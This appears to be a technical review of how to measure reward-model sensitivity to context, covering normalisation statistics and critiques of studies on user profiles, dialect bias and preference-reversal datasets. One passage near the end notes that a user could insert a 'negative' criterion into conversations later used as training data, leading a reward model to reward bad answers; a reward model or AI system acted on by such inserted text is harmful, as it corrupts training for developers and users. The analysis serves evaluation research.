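For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give an R of 2.8. If adding a profile lowered R to 2.3, the model would be predicting a less satisfied user. That prediction could be correct even if the response suits this user as well as any other, since some people are harder to please.

A judge that follows a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, also produces scores with a stated meaning, but judges differ in how strictly they apply it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges graded the same responses from eleven models. They ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement), but one gave the untrained model 54.1 points and the other gave it 33.7. A 10-point fall under one judge therefore may not be equivalent to a 10-point fall under the other.

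Developers of pairwise models sometimes set the zero point by convention. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt. Developers can also add a penalty such as λ(r(c, x, y₁) + r(c, x, y₂))² to the loss, which pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. A score of 0 then means roughly "as good as a typical training response in this context". If a profile makes every available answer worse, the scores may not fall, because the zero point moves with the context.

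An offset can carry information even when the training data don't determine it, because a network's weights also reflect what it learned from other prompts and before reward training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models, three of them trained only on pairs, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve reference responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the mean rating of the top 30% of pooled responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, so the subtracted part had helped to identify good responses.

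That part also contains much that human ratings don't reflect. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset with a different rating procedure, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores and for essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. A cut-off score that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but it kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. These experiments compared prompts rather than user profiles, so they don't establish how much information an offset between profiles carries, but they give a tester reason to report the offset separately rather than discard it.

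### Dividing by a spread

The table lists common ways to make shifts comparable across reward models. D is the margin shift of one pair, D̄ is its average over pairs, and SD is the standard deviation.

| Measure | Formula | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall spread | D̄ / SD of all the model's scores | Comparing models with different score ranges |
| Within-question spread | D̄ / SD of the scores of responses to one question | Relating a shift to the differences that best-of-n relies on |
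| Cohen's d, pooled | (mean m′ − mean m) / √((SD_m² + SD_m′²) / 2) | Relating a shift to how much margins vary across pairs |
| Cohen's d, paired | D̄ / SD of D | Measuring how consistent a shift is |
| Preference probability | σ(m′) − σ(m) | Expressing a shift in terms of human choices |
| Rank | Rank under c′ − rank under c | Finding out whether a response would still win best-of-n |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs in which m and m′ have opposite signs | Counting changed decisions |
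| Share of variance | Sum of squares due to context / total sum of squares | Summarising many contexts at once |

Dividing a change in score by the overall spread of a model's scores can make equally sensitive models look different, because that spread includes differences between prompts, which pairwise training does not determine. In their appendix, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding a suitable constant for each prompt can give these differences any share of the total variance from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose two reward models both have a standard deviation of 1 within each question and a margin shift of 0.4. If differences between prompts make up 34% of the first model's variance, its overall standard deviation is 1 / √0.66, or 1.23, and the normalised shift is 0.33. If they make up 64% of the second model's variance, its overall standard deviation is 1.67 and the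 normalised shift is 0.24. The second model therefore appears about a quarter less sensitive, even though both react identically to the context.

Dividing by the spread among responses to the same question avoids this problem because the offset cancels. But this spread can be tiny when the responses are nearly alike. A margin shift of 0.02 divided by a spread of 0.05 is 0.4, the same as a shift of 0.4 divided by a spread of 1.

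The same difficulty arises in training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge whose developers sampled several verdicts for each pair of responses and rewarded each verdict relative to the group's average. They chose not to divide by the group's standard deviation as well, because in 78% of groups all the verdicts favoured the same response, and dividing would have magnified small differences in calibration.

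A tester can reduce the problem by averaging the variances over all questions and then taking the square root, so that one question with nearly identical responses can't dominate. The spread still depends on which responses the tester sampled. A policy that varies its answers gives a larger denominator than one that repeats itself, so every reward model in a comparison should score the same responses.

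### Two versions of Cohen's d

Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. A paired test has two natural choices of standard deviation, and they can give very different values of d. The pooled version uses the spread of the scores or margins, while the paired version uses the spread of their differences between the two contexts.

Suppose a neutral-looking change of context raises half of a model's scores by 0.1 and the other half by 0.3. The mean shift is 0.2 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the paired version gives d = 2, far above the 0.8 usually considered large. But if the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 2.0, the mean shift is only 0.1 standard deviations. The paired d is large because the shift is very regular, even though it is small compared with the ordinary differences between scores.

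If the spread is the same in both contexts and ρ is the correlation between a response's two scores, then

d_paired = d_pooled / √(2(1 − ρ)).

The two versions are equal when ρ is 0.5. In a context test the response and the question are the same both times, so ρ is usually close to 1 and the paired version becomes large. In the example, ρ is about 0.999, which makes d_paired 20 times d_pooled.

The paired version of d can also hide a strong reaction. If a context raises half the margins by 2.0 and lowers the other half by 1.8, the mean shift is 0.1 and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.9, so d is about 0.05 even though every margin has moved by at least 1.8. The root mean square of the shifts, about 1.9, would show how large they are.

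Harry and colleagues report values of d as extreme as −1.16 for a profile compared with no profile. If they used the pooled version of d, scores fell by more than their typical variation. If they used the paired version, the fall could be small but recur on most questions. When each question has only one response, the pooled spread comes from differences between questions, including offsets that pairwise training doesn't determine.

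*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the paired version of d. It computes the probability that a reward model assigns to the preferred response before and after a change to the input, then divides the mean drop by the standard deviation of the drops. Multiplying this d by the square root of the number of pairs gives the statistic t. The paper then obtains a p-value for t by randomly flipping the signs of the drops. With enough pairs, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. For example, a d of 0.1 gives t = 5 with 2,500 pairs.

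To guard against this, Zang and colleagues reject a model only if the effect is significant and exceeds a tolerance that the user sets. The safeguard is sensible, but they use the tolerance in two incompatible ways. They define it as a fall in average probability, but their decision rule compares it with d. If the probability falls by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.001, d is 2, which would exceed a tolerance of 0.5 even though the model's preferences had barely changed.

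### Probabilities and saturation

Converting margins to probabilities gives a unit that people can interpret without knowing a model's score range. The drawback is that the curve σ flattens as margins grow. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is steepest for ties and nearly flat when one response is far ahead. The same margin shift of 0.4 has these effects:

| Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
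|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 99.97% | 99.98% | 0.01 |

A context that halved a margin from 8 to 4 would lower the probability by less than 2 points. But during reinforcement learning, the policy's odds depend on the margin itself, through the factor e^(margin / β). Reporting only probabilities could therefore hide a change that substantially affects training.

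Any error in a model's scale also distorts its probabilities. Suppose a second reward model always gives margins four times those of the model in the opening example. It ranks every pair the same way, but when its margin rises from 4.0 to 5.6, its probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.6%. The second model appears one fifth as sensitive because it is more confident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need trustworthy probabilities, such as safety filters.

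Peng and colleagues use Platt scaling, a common method that converts a margin into a confidence with the formula σ(a × margin + b). They estimate a and b on half of a test set and check the result on the other half. For a context test, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses should turn a probability of p into 1 − p. The tester should also use the same a under both contexts, because fitting it separately could hide the effect of a context that makes the model more or less decisive. In the example above, fitting both models' margins to the same human choices would make the second model's a one quarter of the first's, and the two probability changes would match.

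### Ranks, flips and shares of variance

Ranks don't depend on a model's offset or scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses them to compare reward models with different score ranges. Each model scores 7,530 items as answers to the same prompt. The paper then computes Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tester can compute the same statistic for one reward model under two contexts. If there are no ties, τ equals 1 − 2f, where f is the flip rate over all pairs, so a flip rate of 10% corresponds to a τ of 0.8.

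Ranks are limited because they discard the distances between scores. A response can drop from first to fifth place because of a shift of 0.01 if four others are close behind, or stay first after losing 3 points if it was far ahead. Averaging ranks also needs care. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses average inverse rank to examine whether reward models favour text from the language model they started from. A fall from first to second place lowers the inverse rank by 0.5, while a fall from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.01. That weighting suits a test of best-of-n, where only first place counts, but is less suitable for measuring general sensitivity.

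Flip rates are easy to understand and need no calibration, but they depend heavily on how close the two scores in each pair are. Suppose changing the context adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to each margin. A pair with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−|m| / 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 34% for a margin of 0.2 and 2.3% for a margin of 1. The same reward model would therefore look more sensitive to context on a benchmark of close pairs than on a benchmark of easy ones.

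Some ordinary test sets contain many close pairs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained one small reward model with the same settings, the versions ranked 15% to 19% of pairs differently. A context that flips 10% of the pairs in such a set has changed fewer decisions than retraining would. It helps to report flips separately for small, medium and large original margins, and to count right-to-wrong flips separately from wrong-to-right flips. The flip rate is also meaningful only if the model ranks the test set well, since a model that always prefers the longer response would never flip when only the context changed.

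The share of variance explained by context, often written η², summarises the effect of any number of contexts as one figure between 0 and 1. It doesn't show which contexts raise or lower the score, and it depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If two contexts differ by a constant 0.4 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each context, context explains about 4% of the variance. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the same difference explains 50%.

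η² is hard to compare between question sets. For the reward model ArmoRM, Harry and colleagues found that profiles explained 2.8% of the variance in scores on 77 opinion questions and 22.2% on 50 everyday dilemmas. They conclude that the dilemmas differentiate the model's behaviour more effectively. But the higher percentage could also arise because scores vary less from one dilemma to the next, and η² alone can't distinguish these explanations. A high η² also doesn't show that a context changes any ranking, because η² fully counts a shift that a context applies equally to every score.

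### A reporting recipe

The following procedure is a recommendation derived from these arguments, not an established standard.

1. Before scoring anything, choose the pairs, decide which response in each pair comes first, and write down what the change of context should do to the margin. Use several responses per question, say eight or more, with at least one that suits each context. Give the same responses to every reward model.
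2. Score each response with no added text, with a control context and with the context of interest. The effect of the content is the margin under the context of interest minus the margin under the control. In the opening example, suppose that a neutral paragraph of the same length gives A 1.1 and B −0.1, a margin of 1.2. Half of the apparent effect of 0.4 then comes from adding text, and the profile's content accounts for the other 0.2.
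3. Report the average margin shift in the model's own units, together with its root mean square. Report the average score shift separately, and explain whether the model's training gives it a meaning.
4. Add two normalised figures. One is the average margin shift divided by the within-question spread, computed under the control context and pooled over questions. The other is the change in preference probability, with the slope a fitted to human choices on other questions. Neither depends on the context offset. The first needs no human labels, and the second relates the shift to decisions that people make.
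5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the responses and contexts that belong to each, recompute every statistic, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling pairs instead would make the interval far too narrow. Ten responses to a question form 45 pairs, so 100 questions give 4,500 margin shifts. If shifts from the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8 times what it would be for independent shifts. The 4,500 shifts give only about as much precision as 460 independent ones, and the correct interval is about three times as wide as one that treats them all as independent.

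Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample prompts in this way. When they compare training methods, they also resample the random seeds, since a difference between two training runs may not recur when the training is repeated. The same precaution applies to claims that one training method makes reward models less sensitive to context than another.

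## Experiments that change the persona or state of the user

Harry and colleagues kept each response fixed and changed only a description of the user's psychology. They conclude that describing the user as vulnerable raises an answer's score with some reward models and lowers it with others. The scores do change, but the published figures provide little evidence that vulnerability is the cause.

### One answer, seven conditions

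To write the descriptions, Harry and colleagues built Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts per person from different forums. GPT-4o filled in four psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. Its answers gave each post a score on each of 26 scales, covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

Differences between people accounted for about 26% of the variance in these scores, and differences between posts by the same person for the other 74%. The paper attributes the larger share to people's changing states, such as feeling anxious in one forum and confident in another. But its method can't separate changes of state from measurement error, which may be large. The researchers extracted evidence from the posts in two ways, and the two sets of scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. (They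 agreed better on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71.)

The reward-model experiment used profiles of groups rather than following individuals from one state to another. A clustering algorithm sorted the posts into six groups, and the researchers made a profile card for each. A card lists personality scores, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, followed by guidance on emotional expression, communication style and decisions. The prompt introduces the card as the user's psychological profile and places it before the question. The condition without a profile omits the card and adds no other text in its place.

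The 127 questions consist of 77 on public opinion, such as whether consumerism threatens "our culture", and 50 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each question without seeing any profile. Three reward models scored each answer under all seven conditions.

The table gives the difference between each profile and no profile as Cohen's d. It also gives each profile's score for neuroticism, the questionnaire's term for a tendency towards anxiety.

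| Profile | Neuroticism (1–5) | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and vulnerable | 4.25 | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-actualised | 4.00 | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Nonconformist and sceptical | 3.69 | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Risk-seeking and detached | 3.39 | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Supportive and conventional | 3.25 | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven and assertive | 2.88 | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

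The conditions explained between 7% and 30% of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model. They explained more of it on the dilemmas (38% for Skywork and 60% for DeBERTa) than on the opinion questions (6% and 23%).

Harry and colleagues interpret the top row as a paradox in which ArmoRM predicts that distressed users will like the answer and Skywork predicts that they will dislike it. They argue that training with ArmoRM would teach a language model to prioritise vulnerable users, and training with Skywork would do the opposite.

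### Do the models respond to vulnerability?

None of the three reward models singles out the distressed profile. ArmoRM raises scores as much for the self-actualised profile, which describes a compassionate and disciplined person, as for the distressed one. Skywork lowers scores by the same amount for the distressed and risk-seeking profiles. DeBERTa lowers them slightly less for the distressed profile than for the driven one.

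Skywork barely distinguishes the profiles. Its values of d for the six profiles lie within 0.10 of one another and average −1.07. If we treat each model's values of d as lying on one scale, the contrast between any profile and no profile accounts for 99% of the variance between the seven conditions for Skywork, 92% for DeBERTa and 69% for ArmoRM.

Adding a long block of text might therefore have caused most of the change for Skywork and DeBERTa. The experiment can't rule this out because it has no control context, such as a card of similar length and layout about something irrelevant like the user's kitchen appliances. If that card also lowered Skywork's scores by about 1.07, the user's distress would explain little or none of the drop.

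ArmoRM's results vary more. Its effects put the six profiles in almost the same order as their neuroticism scores, with only the top two swapped (a rank correlation of 0.94). ArmoRM may therefore be reacting to signs of anxiety, but this is only a hypothesis because the profiles differ on 26 scales at once. With six profiles, an unrelated scale has about a 1.7% chance of matching this well in either direction, so we would expect 0.4 such matches by chance among 26 unrelated scales.

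Confirming that anxiety affects ArmoRM's scores would not show that the model favours anxious users. With only one answer per question, the effect might be just a context offset, a shift that applies equally to every answer to a prompt. A policy trained on comparisons within each prompt would then learn nothing about which users to prioritise. The offset could matter if a developer pooled conversations from many users and kept those above a single cut-off score, because more of the anxious users' conversations would pass.

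A lower score may also be correct, because GPT-4o wrote its answers without a profile, so they don't account for the user's distress or the guidance on the card. For example, one dilemma is about whether it is wrong to ghost someone instead of having a difficult conversation. A brisk answer might suit a confident user but give an anxious one too little reassurance.

Harry and colleagues say in their appendix that they chose dilemmas for which the appropriate answer would depend on the user's psychology. This conflicts with their rule that the same answer should receive the same score whoever is asking. Skywork's and DeBERTa's scores may also have fallen because a general answer could be better tailored to any user described, but this does not explain ArmoRM's higher scores.

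A stronger test would use two answers to the ghosting question. One could acknowledge the user's anxiety and suggest a short message to send, while the other could only advise having the conversation today. The reassuring answer's margin over the direct one should be larger under the distressed card than under the driven card. If the margin were 0.9 under the distressed card, −0.1 under the driven card and 0.2 under the control, the distressed card's content would have moved it by 0.7 towards reassurance, and the driven card's content would have moved it by 0.3 towards directness.

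Demir and colleagues make a similar comparison in one of their methods for training policies. They take responses to two prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender, and score both sets under the same prompt. Before scoring, they use fixed rules to change any demographic words in the responses, so that "She can call tomorrow" becomes "He can call tomorrow" for a male user. Because the prompt is the same, any remaining difference in average score comes from the responses.

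### Changing one attribute at a time

Chameleon's cards differ in many ways, so even with two answers per question, we could not tell which part of a profile matters. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design that changes exactly one attribute. It studies language models that answer in the role of a described person, not reward models, but its method of measurement applies to both.

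Each prompt contains four examples, a short statement about the person, a situation and a choice between answers A and B. Two prompts might differ only in whether the person has a higher or lower tolerance for risk. The effect of the attribute is the change in the log odds of answer A:

d = log[p(A) / p(B)] under one value − log[p(A) / p(B)] under the other.

Here d is the difference in the log odds of A between the two conditions, not Cohen's d. If the probability of A is 75% with high risk tolerance and 60% with low, the odds are 3 and 1.5, and d is log 2, or 0.69. For a reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds equal the margin, so d is also the margin shift.

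Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 user attributes, including demographics, values, health and daily habits. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair a base model and a version with further training. The effect of further training varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, for example, it strengthened the effects of 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task type, but weakened the effects of gender in all three task types.

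The researchers then tested whether such patterns hold for new questions. They used 181 questions to estimate a multiplier for each combination of attribute and task, which describes how much the further training strengthened or weakened the attribute's effect. On 45 new questions, these multipliers predicted OLMo-3's responses slightly better than one common multiplier did, with a typical error of 1.010 in log odds instead of 1.054. The improvement was statistically significant in only two of the seven pairs after correction for multiple tests.

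Multipliers from one pair of models were even less useful for another. After Zhou and colleagues rescaled them to suit the new pair, the multipliers still predicted worse than a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. Rewording the prompts also changed the pattern. In all six pairs tested, estimating new multipliers for the new wording gave better predictions than rescaling the old ones. If reward models behave similarly, results from one model or prompt template would be a poor guide to another.

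The old and new multipliers had looked almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but subtracting each set's average reduced the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. For Chameleon, the same subtraction reduces the correlation between the six effects for DeBERTa and Skywork from 0.99 to 0.35. Both reward models give lower scores when a profile is present, but six values are little evidence that they lower scores more for the same users.

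Zhou and colleagues also compared models with human surveys and found that choosing the model that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with people's answers. Adjusting the models' confidence reversed most of this decline but did not correct errors in how the models ordered the groups. Researchers testing a reward model need similar human evidence to judge whether a shift in the predicted direction is too large or too small.

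Answering as a person also differs from judging an answer to that person. In a second experiment, Harry and colleagues tested whether three language models adapt to users, but the prompts instructed the models to answer *as* the person in the profile. The experiment therefore measured role-playing rather than the help that such a person would receive. The models' answers changed when a profile was present but differed little between profiles. The paper's conclusion that anxious and confident users receive essentially the same response overlooks this distinction.

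### Dialect in the question and in the response

Users also reveal things about themselves through how they write. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the dialect of a question changes the score of a fixed answer. It used about 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. Ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored the same correct answer to both versions of each problem.

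Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant average gap between the two versions, but its direction depended on the task. Across the models, scores were 0.43 points higher after the standard version for algorithm problems and 0.14 points lower for planning problems. The differences were at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI had average gaps in opposite directions, +0.41 and −0.19, although both were built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, one on the base version and the other on the version trained to follow instructions.

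As in Chameleon, the gaps might be only context offsets. Scoring a wrong answer as well would show whether dialect narrows the margin between right and wrong answers. This would be easy to do, because Yang converted the problems to multiple choice and each one already comes with wrong answers.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used pairs of responses to test 17 reward models. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark, leaving out those that involve programming. They then converted the texts from mainstream English to African American Language (AAL), their preferred term, using rules based on research into AAL. They also compared 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAL and their mainstream English equivalents.

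| What changes | What stays the same | Result across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect of the question and both responses | Which response counts as better | Accuracy is 1 to 7 percentage points lower in AAL, 4 on average |
| Dialect of the response | A question in AAL | All score the mainstream response higher (d from 0.34 to 0.85) |
| Dialect of the response | A question in mainstream English | All score the mainstream response higher (d from 0.39 to 0.96) |
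| Dialect of a human-written text | An empty prompt | Nine score AAL higher, six score mainstream English higher and two show no significant difference |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model ranked a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the text was in AAL. The conversion changed the question and both responses, so it's unclear from this example which change reversed the ranking.

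The tests with a fixed question are more informative about training, because any offset from the question cancels. They suggest that the dialect of the response matters much more than whether it matches the user's. For 13 of the 17 models, mainstream responses had a smaller advantage after an AAL question, but the reduction in d was never more than 0.11. Training with these models would reward a policy for answering in mainstream English, whichever dialect the user writes in.

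That incentive may be consistent with what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A fair test of matching would therefore need to ask AAL speakers which response they prefer.

The converted texts may also sound unnatural. In an earlier evaluation of the rules that imitate pronunciation, AAL-speaking linguistics students gave the converted texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that penalises stilted writing would therefore appear to penalise AAL. The mixed results for human-written texts fit this explanation, but tweets without a prompt also differ greatly from the texts that reward models usually score. Responses written by AAL speakers to realistic questions would help show whether reward models penalise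 AAL itself or only the stilted writing that conversion produces.

### Groups that ask different questions

Paired tests usually assume that different groups ask the same questions. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic. People's questions reflect their lives and work, and users rarely state their race, gender or occupation in a prompt. A reward model could pass every test that swaps these labels and still give lower scores to the kinds of conversation one group tends to have.

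Song and colleagues compared eight academic fields, which they treat as occupational groups. They collected 2,000 research papers from each field. For each paper, the prompt asked for an abstract to fit the title, and the response was the paper's real abstract. They assume that expert-written abstracts are of equal quality, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score. All eight reward models they tested gave the fields significantly different average scores.

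This is not a paired test, because both the prompt and the response differ between fields. The gaps might arise, for example, because economics titles predict their abstracts better than mathematics titles do, or because the abstracts differ in length. They may also reflect offsets between prompts.

To compare reward models, the study divides the largest gap between fields by the model's average score. The resulting percentage depends on an arbitrary constant in the scores. For example, if two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average, but adding 8.5 to every score lowers this to 10% without changing the gap. One model's figure is −112% because its average score is negative.

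This weakens the paper's conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest. Nemotron-4-340B, then first on RewardBench, has a gap of only 12% by this measure. But it has the second-largest disparity of the eight models on a statistic that compares the variation between fields with the variation within them, and that would not change if a constant were added to all of a model's scores.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by defining fairness through rankings. It requires a reward model to be equally likely to rank two responses correctly for each group. Every comparison stays within one prompt, so an offset can't affect the result. The groups can ask different questions, but one group's pairs may then be harder to rank. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test removes that difference by using the same pairs in both dialects.

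Other studies vary the person a response describes or appears to come from. Demir and colleagues cite a study in which adding "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise identical responses changed reward models' preferences. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender in generated images predicted the scores of image reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) covers two age groups and 31 nationalities, but takes them from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people in those groups. None of these studies isolates the effect of the user's identity.

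Tests that fix the response and change only the user's age, nationality or expertise are harder to find. Expertise would be a useful first test because we can predict which way the score should move, as in the potassium example. Changing the user from a bus driver to a baker would be a control, since neither job gives a reason to prefer clinical shorthand.

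## Experiments in which a stated goal should reverse the preference

A reversal test scores the same two responses under two contexts with different stated goals and checks that the preferred response switches. For example, a draft about vitamins should beat a draft about restaurant sales if a student needs an essay for a nutrition class, but the draft about sales should win if the essay is for a business competition. Stated goals leave less room for disagreement than personality profiles, where readers can disagree about whether changing the user's profile should change an answer's score.

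A reward model that ignores context passes any invariance test that changes only the context, but it fails half of any reversal test. The table compares it with two other hypothetical reward models.

| Reward model | Judgements that change with an irrelevant context | Accuracy in a reversal test | Pairs ranked correctly under both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 0% | 50% | 0% |
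| Chooses at random each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the context correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy in a reversal test doesn't distinguish the first two models, so it helps to also report the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly under both contexts. If the accuracy is a, this share lies between 2a − 1 and a. It is 2a − 1 when each error falls on a different pair, and a when the model is wrong under both contexts for every pair it gets wrong. A model with 75% accuracy could have ranked anywhere from 50% to 75% of the pairs correctly under both contexts.

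A model can also fail by reacting too weakly. Suppose the nutrition draft leads by 1.5 without context, and mentioning the business competition moves the margin by 1.0 towards the other draft. The nutrition draft still leads by 0.5, so the test records the same error as for a model that ignored the competition. Only the margin shift distinguishes the two models.

### Pineapple on pizza

The paired contexts that Pitis and colleagues designed for this purpose form a dataset of over 20,000 items called Reasonable Preference Reversal. In one example, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamins, fibre and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. (As the paper prints them, both are single introductory paragraphs, so neither is the essay that the user requested. The flaw is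 common to both and doesn't affect which one suits the goal.)

The dataset expresses each goal as both a criterion and a scenario. A criterion is a short sentence that states what the response should contain, such as nutritional and historical facts, or the economic impact on the food industry. A scenario describes the situation behind the request, such as a nutrition project or a business studies competition.

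GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the contexts and responses. The researchers started with 42,000 prompts that had no explicitly correct answer. For each one, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to write two criteria that reasonable people might adopt and two good responses, each clearly better under a different criterion. The instructions ruled out direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the results, with instructions to reject doubtful ones, and turned the remaining criteria into scenarios, which went through another review.

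Without context, the nine models tested chose the intended response between 49% and 52% of the time, as the design requires. On Preference Bench, an older dataset that also supplies criteria, the reward model UltraRM scored 88.8% without the criteria and 91.0% with them. The better response in that dataset is usually better under any sensible criterion.

### What models from 2024 could do

The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the intended preference when the context was present. UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary classifier reward models. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral CARM, a context-conditioned reward model, by fine-tuning Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples, many of them from their own training set.

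| Evaluator | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion parameters) | 87.6 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral RM (7 billion) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral CARM (7 billion) | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| People, on 100 samples | 97.0 | 95.0 | – |

The two ordinary reward models clearly used the criteria, although their developers had not trained them to do so. Scenarios were harder to use than criteria, which name the feature that matters. With a scenario, the evaluator has to work out that feature. UltraRM's accuracy of 77.3% on scenarios implies that it would rank between 55% and 77% of the pairs correctly under both contexts.

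GPT-4 Turbo did 15 points worse with scenarios than with criteria, even though it had written both. The grading method may explain part of the drop. The model graded each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, without writing an explanation first, so two responses could easily receive the same grade.

Mistral CARM's scores of 98.5% and 96.2% come from test items that GPT-4 Turbo had produced in the same way as the training items. Multifaceted Bench, a set of responses that other researchers had released, written under varied system prompts, is a better check on whether the skill carries over. Pitis and colleagues formed 918 comparisons from it by pairing responses to the same question. Mistral CARM scored 78.7%, 11 points above the model it started from but 17 points below its own result on scenarios. The benchmark's creators had not designed its system prompts to produce clear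 reversals, so some pairs may have no obvious winner. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell how many of the errors come from the models.

### Asking for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also added two contexts that are hard to overlook to 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two responses. Under the "negative" criterion, the user wants examples of bad answers, so poor responses should receive higher ratings. Under the "nonsense" criterion, responses should make no sense and ratings should be random. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the original votes.

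| Evaluator | No context | Nonsense | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral CARM | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

If an evaluator agreed with 77.1% of the votes and then reversed every judgement, its agreement would fall to 22.9%. Under the negative criterion, UltraRM moved about a tenth of the way from 77.1% to 22.9%, Mistral CARM almost half of the way, and GPT-4 Turbo about three quarters.

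UltraRM evidently reacts to such instructions, but the effect depends heavily on the questions and responses that accompany them. On Preference Bench, the same negative criterion reduced its agreement from 88.8% to 46.7%.

The nonsense criterion is difficult to interpret because it contains two instructions. If ratings should be random, the target is 50% agreement with the votes. But an evaluator could also reasonably score the more nonsensical response higher, and it would then disagree with most of the votes. An evaluator could even reach 50% by favoring the more nonsensical response on some pairs and ignoring both instructions on others.

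Obeying the negative criterion isn't always desirable either, so whether 72% agreement is a fault depends on who wrote the context. The reward model should follow the criterion if it comes from a developer collecting examples of bad answers. But if a user can insert the same sentence into a conversation later used as training data, following it would reward the policy for bad answers.

### What easy contexts leave untested

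Clear contexts make the intended answer hard to dispute, but they can also let a reward model score well by favouring whichever response shares more words with the context. This would work in the pizza example, where the criterion about nutrition shares "nutritional" and "historical" with the first response, and the criterion about economics shares "economic" and "industry" with the second. A tester could check for this with a context that mentions a subject in order to exclude it, such as "The class has already covered nutrition and needs a different angle."

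Every context in the data also bears on the choice, so the training never includes a context that the model should ignore. The model might therefore learn to react to anything placed before the question. Without context, Mistral CARM was slightly more accurate than Mistral RM on RewardBench (83.8% against 81.8%), so the training had not damaged its general judgement. That comparison doesn't test how it handles an irrelevant context.

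Pitis and colleagues removed prompts with a correct answer, which also excluded cases like the egg question, where the context changes which answer is true. The remaining reversals mostly concern emphasis, style and point of view. They acknowledge that the data are mainly in English, contain only single-turn conversations and come from a language model instead of real users.

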